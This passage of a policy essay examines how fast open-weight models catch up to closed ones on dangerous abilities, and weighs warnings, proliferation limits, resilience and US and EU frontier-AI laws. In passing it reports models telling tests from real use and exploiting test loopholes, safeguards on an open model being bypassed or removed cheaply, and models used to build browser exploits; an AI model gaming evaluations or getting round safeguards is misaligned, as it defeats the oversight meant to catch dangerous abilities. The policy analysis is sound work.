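|---|---|---|
| Before training | The size of the planned run and the data, which hint at likely abilities | The developer |
| Before release | Results of tests for dangerous abilities | The developer and outside testers |
| After release | Who uses the model, and for what | The developer and companies that build products on it |
| After an incident | How the attack worked and what damage it did | The victims |

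Besides a model's test score, a power company needs to know what kind of attack the model makes easier, how much skill and money an attacker would still need, and which of the company's systems are vulnerable. It also needs to know the earliest plausible date of an open release, which may be well before the date the average lag suggests.

Earlier warning lengthens the buffer without slowing anyone down. If Anthropic finished training Mythos in mid-February, as Cloutier and colleagues estimate, it could in principle have warned software companies up to two months before the announcement. In practice the warning would have come later, because Anthropic first had to find out what the model could do.

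Good information isn't enough, though. Bernardi and colleagues describe adaptation as a repeating cycle of assessing a risk, choosing responses, and carrying them out while measuring whether they work. Governments can get stuck at the last step. With smoking, they took decades to act after the harms were widely understood.

Toner accepts that the buffer may be too short. Critical infrastructure may be too hard to overhaul in time, or several threats may arrive at once. Someone might also find a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking, which would leave no buffer. This last worry is realistic, because better scaffolds have already improved existing models in other fields.

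Mythos Preview was the first large test of this approach, and the results are hard to interpret. Finding a vulnerability doesn't fix it, and a fix protects only people who have installed it. But Blanco (2026) reports in *GLM-5.3* that Nathan Lambert had seen no serious attack publicly attributed to GLM-5.3 by 6 October, more than a month after Z.ai published the model's weights. Perhaps the defenders' head start worked, or Anthropic had overestimated the danger, or attackers needed longer or concealed what they were using.

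Attackers use open models, and not only the most capable ones. In a joint report, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's committee on the Chinese Communist Party describe break-ins at several of South Korea's largest banks in late September and early October. According to public reports, the attacker used an open-source hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model.

### Lengthen it by limiting the spread

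If defenders can't prepare fast enough, governments could try to slow the spread. Without intervention, dangerous capabilities will probably become cheap. In the earlier worked example, the cost of training a model with such a capability fell from $1.4 billion to $100,000 in about 3.6 years. Each additional company that can afford to train such a model might publish it or have it stolen.

*Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation* (Kembery, 2024) points out that small, cheap models also escape rules that apply only above a certain amount of training compute. To control them, a government would have to look at algorithms and data as well as large data centres.

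Governments could slow the fall in costs by limiting who gets better chips and methods. If controls reduced the yearly fall from 14-fold to sevenfold, a drop in price that would have taken about 3.6 years would take 4.9, giving defenders about 15 more months.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) gives the most detailed plan, which is for states to treat advanced AI chips much as they treat enriched uranium. Sellers would need licences that record where each chip goes, inspectors would check that it was still there, and chips could switch themselves off if moved to the wrong country. Companies would protect their models' weights against terrorists and disloyal employees. The plan doesn't try to keep out a rival superpower's spies, because that could take years and would drive away many foreign researchers.

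They would also have companies check the identity of users, such as virologists, who need dangerous knowledge for legitimate work. They propose an international ban on publishing the weights of any model as capable as an expert virologist.

The case for restriction is strongest for biological weapons. An engineered virus can spread by itself, so one attack could kill a very large number of people before defenders could learn from smaller ones. Safeguards offer little protection once a model is public. Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards against cyber misuse 64% to 100% of the time. The same techniques failed against Claude models with safeguards. The House committee says removing the safeguards altogether costs only a few thousand dollars in computing.

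Toner reads Hendrycks and colleagues as proposing that governments maintain such controls indefinitely, which she argues would be ineffective and threaten freedom. But Hendrycks and colleagues call nonproliferation "not a permanent solution" and say it gives policymakers time to make society more resilient. Toner supports limited measures that delay wide access. The two sides therefore nearly agree that some delay is useful, and disagree mainly about how much state control it justifies.

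### Hundreds of separate decisions

A delay works only if everyone who could release the capability holds back. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, explain why this is unlikely even among well-meaning people. In their model, a release would do more harm than good, but each developer estimates its value with some random error and publishes if the estimate is positive. The most optimistic developer therefore decides for everyone. If each developer has a chance *p* of making this mistake, and their errors are independent, the chance that at least one of *N* developers publishes is

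1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*

With 300 developers and a 1% chance each, this is about 95%.

| Chance that each developer publishes | 10 developers | 50 developers | 300 developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 39% | 95% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 5% | 26% |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 0.5% | 3% |

The last column probably overstates the danger from small developers. Most of them modify models that are already public, and another variant usually gives attackers little they didn't already have. The most important decisions are made by companies that could be the first to release a dangerous capability, and there may be only ten such companies.

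But 1% is far too low for a company that normally publishes its models, and one company with a 95% chance of publishing creates the same risk of a release as 300 with a 1% chance each. On 14 August Z.ai warned that GLM-5.3 was very good at exploiting security flaws, and said it would delay the weights for two weeks to strengthen its safety controls (Axios, *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*, 2026). *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai released the weights under a permissive licence after working with selected security partners.

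Bostrom and colleagues recommend that people in this position become more cautious as the number of others who could act grows. They can pool their evidence, or each ask what they would conclude if they were the only one in favour. If errors are normally distributed, a developer with a 1% chance of publishing does so only when it overestimates the value by at least 2.33 standard deviations. To cut the risk for a group of 300 from 95% to 5%, each developer would have to lower its own chance to about 0.02%. It could do this by publishing only when the benefits appear to exceed the harms by at least 1.25 standard deviations.

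That might work among researchers who trust each other, but competing companies have reasons to publish that are unrelated to the common good. Extra caution also blocks some beneficial releases.

The curse also works in reverse, when one participant can spoil an agreement. If a ban on publishing certain models needed 20 countries to join, and each had an independent 95% chance of joining, the chance that all of them joined would be 36%. If any country stayed out, a developer could publish from there.

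### What governments have tried and proposed

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreigner access to its Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models, including foreigners inside the United States. Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for all its customers worldwide (Khawam 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). As a result, American defenders lost access too, while open models stayed available. Khawam thinks export controls can still work at the right chokepoints, but not on weights that are already public.

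Later proposals targeted Chinese open models. Some administration officials suggested export controls and other restrictions in retaliation for alleged distillation, according to Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*. Lawfare reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said sanctions were "on the table", and that another proposal would make companies liable for hosting Chinese models. Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 230 other companies and organisations signed a letter opposing broad restrictions on open models.

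In November the House committees compared Chinese models to Huawei's network equipment, which Congress eventually had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace. The committees want the government to find out where Chinese models are running, punish illicit distillation and help build an American alternative. A bill before Congress would also promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026).

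These proposals deal with dependence on China more than with the spread of dangerous capabilities. A good American open model would make the United States less dependent, but an attacker could download it just as easily.

A decision by the Chinese government could have a larger effect. The House committee says China has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models. If the restrictions covered the weights, small developers everywhere could lose their best base models, and the buffer might lengthen considerably without any American action.

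### Rely on it less

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, think governments should depend less on keeping capabilities scarce. In a 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they argue that restriction can gain only a few months, because the techniques for building AI are widely known and AI has no equivalent of the enriched uranium needed for bombs. A government that wanted more time would have to control open models, then paid access to closed ones, and perhaps the movement of researchers. It would also be relying on a single barrier, which would fail if a discovery made training much cheaper. The damage would be worse if nobody had prepared.

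They prefer resilience, the ability to withstand harm and recover from it. Better hospital backups and faster software updates help even if the forecast was wrong or the attacker didn't use AI, unlike preparation for one forecast threat. They want governments to pay for security testing at schools, hospitals and power grids as well as technology companies. They would defend against biological attacks by concentrating on the materials, equipment and practical skill that an attacker needs even with good advice from a model.

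Kapoor and Narayanan's main example is software that searches automatically for security flaws. For years, such tools have been able to search on a scale no human could match, and anyone can download them. Defenders benefited more than attackers because they had better access to their own systems. Kapoor and Narayanan also recall that the US government once tried to restrict encryption and opened a criminal investigation into a programmer who released encryption software. The government later dropped most of these restrictions, and encryption now protects online banking and shopping.

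These examples don't settle the matter. Encryption mainly protects its users, so wide access helped defence, whereas a model that can build attacks helps both attackers and defenders. Attackers who found a flaw also used to need a lot of skilled work to exploit it. GLM-5.3 can do much of that work, although not reliably. According to Blanco, it built working attacks in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview.

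Defenders of open models add that restriction would take away large benefits. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) argues that a mixture of open and closed models lets defensive tools spread widely. Just Security notes that most governments, universities and start-ups will never be able to build a frontier model, and many can't afford to depend on expensive closed ones. It argues that if American companies stopped releasing open models, these users would turn to Chinese ones and China's progress wouldn't slow. Open weights also let outside researchers examine a model without the developer's permission.

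Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who now works at OpenAI, makes the opposite economic argument, that open models discourage investment in frontier models. *Open Models, Closed Minds* rejects this as a misunderstanding of how markets create value. Ball's employer sells closed models, but his argument resembles Schumpeter's point about fast copying.

Few people on either side want to ban open models outright or leave them entirely unrestricted. In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) look for a middle path because open models help research, but nobody can recall them once they are released. Tech Policy Press calls a ban a terrible idea, but sees no reason to exempt open models from requirements to reduce risk.

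The more serious problem with resilience is getting it funded and carried out. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that it takes legislation, funding and cooperation among many agencies, and that the US government is bad at all of these. Restricting a few companies is politically much easier. They conclude that governments should get better at ordinary policymaking, but that could take much longer than the release of the next open model.

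### Where the three answers part

Part of the disagreement is about time. Suppose the first open release is *L* months away, a restriction would add *R* months, and a defender needs *P* months to prepare. The defender is ready in time if

*P* ≤ *L* + *R*

The table uses five months for *L* and three for *R*. The preparation times are invented for illustration.

| Defender | Months needed | Without the restriction | With the restriction |
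|---|---|---|---|
| Browser maker speeding up its updates | 2 | 3 months early | 6 months early |
| Bank replacing vulnerable software | 7 | 2 months late | 1 month early |
| Hospital group replacing old equipment | 36 | 31 months late | 28 months late |

The browser maker mainly needs a warning, so Toner's approach is enough. Only the bank is ready in time with the restriction but late without it. The hospitals are late either way, so they need backups and recovery plans to limit the damage, although a delay would still spare them three months of attacks. If the lag were two years instead of five months, the bank wouldn't need the restriction either.

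Lead time helps only if defenders can use it. There is some reason for optimism in software, because a company with early access to a strong model can look for flaws before attackers find them. AISI makes the same point about defenders with access to the best closed models. Biology is less promising, because a model can explain a dangerous technique in minutes, while testing a vaccine and vaccinating a population take months at best.

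The severity of the worst attack matters even more. Resilience works well against attacks that society can survive and learn from, such as bank break-ins. If one successful attack could kill millions, the case for restricting publication is much stronger, even if restriction adds only a few months of lead time. Kapoor and Narayanan think the practical obstacles to such an attack give governments other places to intervene, while Hendrycks and colleagues don't want to depend on any single defence.

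Some restrictions burden developers and users more than others. Z.ai's two-week delay caused little inconvenience to anyone, and narrow limits on virology would not affect most users of open models. A general ban on open weights would deprive hundreds of small developers of the models they build on, and it could still fail if one capable company abroad kept publishing.

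## Can evaluation and rules keep up?

The preparation times for the bank and the hospitals were invented, but some real ones are on record. After a new capability appears, somebody has to notice it, build and run a test for it, and add safeguards. Lawmakers may then write rules, and defenders have to put protections in place. These tasks take from days to years.

### How long the work takes

Noticing a capability can take months. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview up to two months after it probably finished training the model, and governments often learn later than developers. In *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, Bengio, Clare and Prunkl explain that they began publishing updates to the *International AI Safety Report* because the field was moving too fast for one report a year. An open model four months behind can appear and spread between yearly editions.

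Even a developer that tests for a dangerous ability may miss it. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests. In June 2026, leaders of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, warned that AI was months away from dramatically accelerating cyber threats. But Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reported that infighting in Washington and confusion over how to measure AI risk were slowing preparations.

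Building a test can cost far more than running it. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) describes an Epoch AI study of whether GLM-5.3 could attack the Firefox browser. The team spent more than $100,000 on computing, including building a realistic test environment and running preliminary trials. Each successful attack then cost about $1,000, and the team gave the model at most 48 hours for it.

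The clearest figure for how long it takes to test a whole model and improve its safeguards is the two weeks for which Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights. But Z.ai chose that period itself, and the safeguards still proved easy to get past, so we can't infer from it how long thorough work takes. At the other extreme, OpenAI held GPT-4 back for 218 days after training it, but it may not have spent all of that time on safety work.

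Laws take longer. A California legislator proposed SB 53, the state's law on advanced AI, on 7 January 2025, and the state enacted it on 29 September, according to AGORA's archived copy, *California SB 53* (2025). It came into force in January 2026, about a year after the proposal. New York's legislature passed its RAISE Act in June 2025. The governor signed it in December, negotiated changes and signed the amended version in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, a summary by the law firm Wiley. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, a year and a half after the legislature first passed it.

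Illinois's governor signed a similar law, SB 315, on 6 July 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. Parts of it apply from January 2027, but according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), the duties to publish a safety framework and undergo audits begin only in January 2028.

Rules can also be delayed. The European Union's AI Act rules on high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026, but an amending law postponed them to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) says the amending law became applicable on 27 July.

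### When defenders have days

Software companies can act much faster than legislatures, but they sometimes have far less time than the lag between models suggests. When Mozilla repairs a security flaw in Firefox, the repair becomes public before users receive the update, so an attacker can study it to find the flaw. Few attackers used to have the expertise to do this in time.

Ament and colleagues tested whether GLM-5.3 could develop working attacks on Firefox alone, using only information that was public when each version came out. It succeeded on all six versions released between 17 September and 26 October 2026. Anthropic had already reported a similar ability in Mythos Preview, but anyone can download GLM-5.3. Attacks on Google's Chrome browser failed at a similar research cost, although they don't regard that as strong evidence that Chrome is safe.

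Firefox and Chrome now ship updates every week, while the model needed less than two days to develop an attack. If Mozilla publishes a repair at a random moment in a seven-day cycle and every user installs the update at the end of it, an attacker who needs two days will finish first in five cases out of seven. Updates every two days would reach users before that attacker finished, but the model's fastest attempt took only 12 hours.

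The lag between open and closed models doesn't help here, because the open model is already available and the race starts again with every repair. Ament and colleagues recommend keeping repairs private until they are ready to ship, and moving them from test versions to users faster.

AI also helps defenders. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 flaws in Firefox in two weeks, 14 of them serious, and that Mozilla shipped fixes to hundreds of millions of users. But finding more flaws creates more work for the people who fix them and install the updates. Epoch AI (2026) counted about 1,550 serious vulnerabilities published by major organisations in June 2026, more than three times the monthly record before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview.

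### Four months or ten

Suppose a closed model shows a dangerous ability in month 0, and an open model matches it either four or ten months later. Four months is Epoch AI's average lag for early 2026, and ten is the top of the range that researchers measured on private tests. If the lag is *L* months, work that takes *d* months must start by month *L* − *d* to be finished by the time the open model arrives. In the table, the two months for building a test are an assumption, the seven months for the bank are the invented figure used earlier, and the other times come from the cases above.

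| Task | Months needed | Latest start, 4-month lag | Latest start, 10-month lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test a model and strengthen its safeguards (Z.ai) | 0.5 | month 3.5 | month 9.5 |
| Build a new test | 2 | month 2 | month 8 |
| Replace a bank's vulnerable software | 7 | 3 months before | month 3 |
| Propose a law and bring it into force (California) | 12 | 8 months before | 2 months before |
| Begin audits after signing a law (Illinois) | 18 | 14 months before | 8 months before |

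With ten months' notice, only the lawmakers have to start before the ability appears. With four, the bank does too.

The table treats each task separately, but the bank may not know what to replace until somebody has tested the model. Building the test, running it and replacing the software takes 9.5 months. That just fits within a ten-month lag, but with a four-month lag the bank finishes five and a half months late. Having the test ready beforehand saves two months, which still isn't enough. The bank also has to shorten the seven-month replacement, for example by finding out now which systems it would replace.

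Evaluators can often build tests early because many dangerous abilities are foreseeable. Lawmakers can write rules that apply only once a model passes a stated test, so they don't have to start a new law in month 0. Both should plan for the earliest plausible open release rather than the average one.

### Whom the American laws reach

The three state laws use the same two thresholds. A "frontier model" is a broadly trained, general-purpose model whose training took more than 10²⁶ calculations, counting any later fine-tuning by the developer. A "large frontier developer" has trained such a model and, with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

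| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold | 10²⁶ | 10²⁶ | 10²⁶ |
| Revenue threshold for large developers | $500 million | $500 million | $500 million |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Yearly independent audit | no | no | from 2028 |

California's law requires all developers above the compute threshold, whatever their revenue, to publish basic information about each new frontier model and report critical incidents. Only large developers must also publish a safety framework and summaries of their risk assessments. The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* closely follow California's law.

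Almost no small developer uses anywhere near 10²⁶ calculations to train a model. If a chip does about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful calculations a second and costs $2 an hour to rent, a training run of that size costs roughly $140 million. Fine-tuning a frontier model probably doesn't make someone a frontier developer either, because the California and New York definitions depend on how much computing power that person has used.

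Even well-funded followers can fall below the threshold. A common estimate of training compute is six times the number of parameters in use times the number of training tokens. For the base model of R1 this gives

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴

which is about a thirtieth of the threshold. The model that made reasoning widely available would have fallen outside all three laws.

A fixed compute threshold also covers less over time. If better algorithms and data cut the compute needed for a given ability tenfold a year, an ability that needed 10²⁶ calculations when Illinois's governor signed SB 315 will need about 3 × 10²⁴ when the audits begin. If they cut it twofold a year, the low end of Epoch AI's range, the ability will still need only about a third of the original compute.

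California's lawmakers wanted to avoid "burdening smaller companies behind the frontier", but they also wrote that models from such companies may one day pose catastrophic risks and need further legislation. The law requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend updates to the definitions every year. But these updates are meant to keep the definitions at the frontier, so they could raise the threshold just as an older dangerous ability becomes cheap to develop.

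### When a modifier takes on duties in Europe

The EU's AI Act also covers smaller models. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a model usually counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ calculations and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. Its provider must document the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data, although providers of truly open models are exempt from some of the documentation. Above 10²⁵ calculations, the Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk". Even if the weights are open, its provider must then also test the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it from theft.

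These duties began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until August 2026, and providers of older models have until August 2027. DeepSeek therefore has two and a half years from R1's release to comply.

In guidelines from July 2025, the European Commission (2025) dealt with people who modify somebody else's model. A modifier becomes a provider only if the change significantly alters the model's generality, abilities or systemic risk. As a rough test, the modification must use more than a third of the compute that went into the original. If the modifier can't know or estimate that amount, a third of the relevant legal threshold replaces it:

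- 3.3 × 10²⁴ calculations if the original model poses systemic risk
- 3.3 × 10²² calculations for other general-purpose models

The larger figure is about what DeepSeek used to train R1's base model. Most small developers can't reach the smaller one either. Luo and colleagues used 3,800 hours of A100 time on DeepScaleR. Even at maximum speed throughout, the chips would have done only about 4 × 10²¹ calculations, an eighth of the limit.

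A modifier who passes the limit must document only the modification and its training data. But if the original model poses systemic risk, the modifier takes on all the duties for such models and must notify the Commission within two weeks.

The Commission acknowledges that few modifications now qualify, and calls the rule mainly forward-looking. A Commission spokesperson told The Stack for *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not* that many European businesses only modify existing models, and that small changes should not create undue burdens. There is a good argument for leaving most modifiers alone, because if every fine-tuned customer-service model needed a full risk assessment, small developers might give up or stop publishing.

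The one-third rule relies on compute, which is a poor measure of how much a modification changes a model's risk. Removing safeguards takes very little training, and merging models or adding scaffolding takes none. The general test of "significant change" could still cover these cases, but a small developer that relies on the one-third rule will reasonably conclude that it has no duties.

Followers may also escape the systemic-risk rules if their models are no longer among the most advanced. The Act defines "high-impact capabilities" by comparison with the best models, and the Commission expects the threshold to rise as those models improve. A provider that used more than 10²⁵ calculations to train a model can argue that the model has fallen behind. A relative standard makes sense for risks that depend on being ahead, but a model that helps someone make a weapon doesn't become less dangerous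 when newer models are better at it. The Commission can also classify smaller models as posing systemic risk, but it again has to compare them with the most advanced ones.

The EU's AI Office can obtain access to a model, request its withdrawal or recall, and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (Wilson Sonsini, *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins*, 2026). So far it has relied mainly on technical talks with companies, according to CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*. A recall would not remove copies that people have already downloaded.

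### Biological models

These rules barely cover AI models that predict or design proteins and other biological molecules. Many of their developers are university groups, such as the team behind RoseTTAFold, and the models need little compute. The first AlphaFold took roughly 3 × 10²⁰ calculations, about 1/300,000 of the American threshold.

Raising or lowering the threshold wouldn't solve this, because the state laws apply only to models trained on broad data and adaptable to many kinds of task. A model that only designs proteins probably doesn't qualify. It also doesn't meet the EU's usual test, which requires a model to generate language, images or video. New York also exempts academic research at accredited colleges and universities in the state.

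The large companies take more precautions with their general models. Bengio and colleagues report that several added safeguards in 2025 because tests could not rule out that new models would help novices develop biological weapons. A university group that publishes a specialised model has no comparable duty under these laws, though it may take precautions voluntarily. Because such models don't follow the language-model frontier, evaluators can't use a lag of four or ten months to predict when a dangerous one will appear. They would need to watch the field directly.

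### Abilities that appear after release

A test before release covers a model as it is on that day, perhaps with the best scaffold its developer can find. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, use the term "non-model gains" for improvements that arrive without a better base model. They describe three kinds:

- **Inference gain** comes from spending more compute when the model answers, for example on longer reasoning or repeated attempts.
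- **Systems gain** comes from tools, scaffolds, teams of agents or fine-tuning for a narrow purpose.
- **Asset gain** comes from something the original testers lacked, such as classified data or specialised equipment.

Small developers can achieve the first two cheaply. Goemans and colleagues cite a Qwen model with only four billion parameters that matched OpenAI's much stronger o3-mini by combining many attempts at an answer. DeepSeek-V3.2 beat Gemini 3, a generally stronger model, on several benchmarks by using 1.5 to 2.5 times as many tokens. Once someone publishes a successful scaffold, others can copy it freely. Asset gains mostly concern governments, and their size is hard for outsiders to estimate.

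These gains often combine. In autumn 2025, a Chinese state-sponsored group built a complex scaffold around Anthropic's Claude Code and used it for cyberattacks. A test of the model alone would not have measured what the whole system could do.

Goemans and colleagues argue that this makes testing before release less effective but not useless. Most of them work at Google DeepMind, which might welcome less attention to its models, but they want to keep the existing rules for models. They also concede that most systems built on a frontier model don't extend its abilities significantly. An evaluator who gave every scaffold equal attention would therefore waste most of their effort.

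They suggest asking a narrower question than what a model can do, namely what somebody with given resources can get it to do in a given time. For small developers, an evaluator might give a team of five people $10,000 and a month to fine-tune the model and build software around it. The result would be more useful to a bank than a single score from release day, but it would go out of date as agents improved and the same team could do more.

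### Training without a data centre

Rules based on compute assume that a government can find the organisation behind a large training run. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) examines two developments that could weaken this assumption. In distributed training, one organisation uses several distant data centres. In decentralised training, many people contribute computers and nobody controls the whole run.

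Both depend on methods that let chips exchange data less often, sometimes by a factor of 500. In one decentralised run, INTELLECT-1, the computers synchronised over the internet only every 38 minutes. Less frequent exchange makes it easier to split a large run among several cloud companies, each of which sees only a small job and may not recognise it as part of a larger one.

The laws partly address this on paper. New York's definition of a person includes groups acting together, and the EU usually treats the coordinator of a joint project as the provider. But a project with no coordinator has nobody to receive a notice or switch the model off.

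For now, the small scale of such training limits the danger. By 2025, start-ups had trained models with about 10 billion parameters this way, but these models did worse than ordinary ones of similar size. Folding@home, a volunteer project that simulated proteins, once reached about 10¹⁸ calculations a second. At that speed, a training run of 10²⁶ calculations would take more than three years, and in practice longer, because AI training would use those computers less efficiently than protein simulation did.

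Kryś and colleagues expect the largest companies to stay ahead, since they have more chips and can adopt any method that works. Decentralised training would matter more if companies stopped publishing open models. Small developers could then pool their computers to improve the models they already had, because the later stages of training need less communication between machines.

### What might close the gap

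Small developers can't all run their own safety evaluations, and testing all their models separately would be impractical. Spending two weeks on each of the 550 variants of R1 that appeared in its first week would take one team 21 years. Public institutes could instead test frontier models and the main open base models, with safeguards removed and good scaffolds added. Defenders could learn from dangerous results in closed models what open models may do some months later, and hundreds of developers could learn from base model results what their variants could inherit. This is probably the best use of a small testing budget, although it would miss specialised models and anything the leading developers keep secret.

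Evaluators could also leave a safety margin for improvements made after a model's release. The best scaffolds in Metaculus's forecasting tournaments improved forecasts about as much as nine months of progress in models. At the frontier's recent pace of 14 points a year on Epoch AI's index, nine months is about 10 points. If an ability became dangerous at 160 points, evaluators would act when a model reached 150. The gain in forecasting may be a poor guide to gains in other fields, so each field would need its own estimate. A wide margin would also delay or restrict many models that never become dangerous.

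Websites such as Hugging Face could watch for variants of the few base models that worry evaluators most. Many models have no recorded parent, so the websites could not rely on what developers declare, but comparing parameters would catch some of the undeclared variants. However, the EU's guidelines make the developer who uploads a model its provider, not the website that hosts it, and people can share files elsewhere. Monitoring would therefore be more useful for learning about new variants early than for stopping their spread.

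Rules on how models are used apply regardless of the developer's size. Goemans and colleagues discuss duties for companies that build systems on models, companies that run AI agents, and cloud providers. Kryś and colleagues note that running open models at scale still requires specialised chips, mostly in data centres, where governments can intervene. Such intervention may deter large operations, but a single attack costing $1,000 is hard to distinguish from ordinary work. Ament and colleagues presented their attacks as a security exercise, and none of the companies that ran GLM-5.3 for them blocked a request.

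Rules aimed at the harmful act depend less on recognising the model or its developer. If companies must screen orders for synthetic DNA, for instance, the check works the same way whether the customer used a frontier model, a university's protein model or no AI at all. Lawmakers can pass such a rule before the next capability appears, without guessing how much compute it will take.
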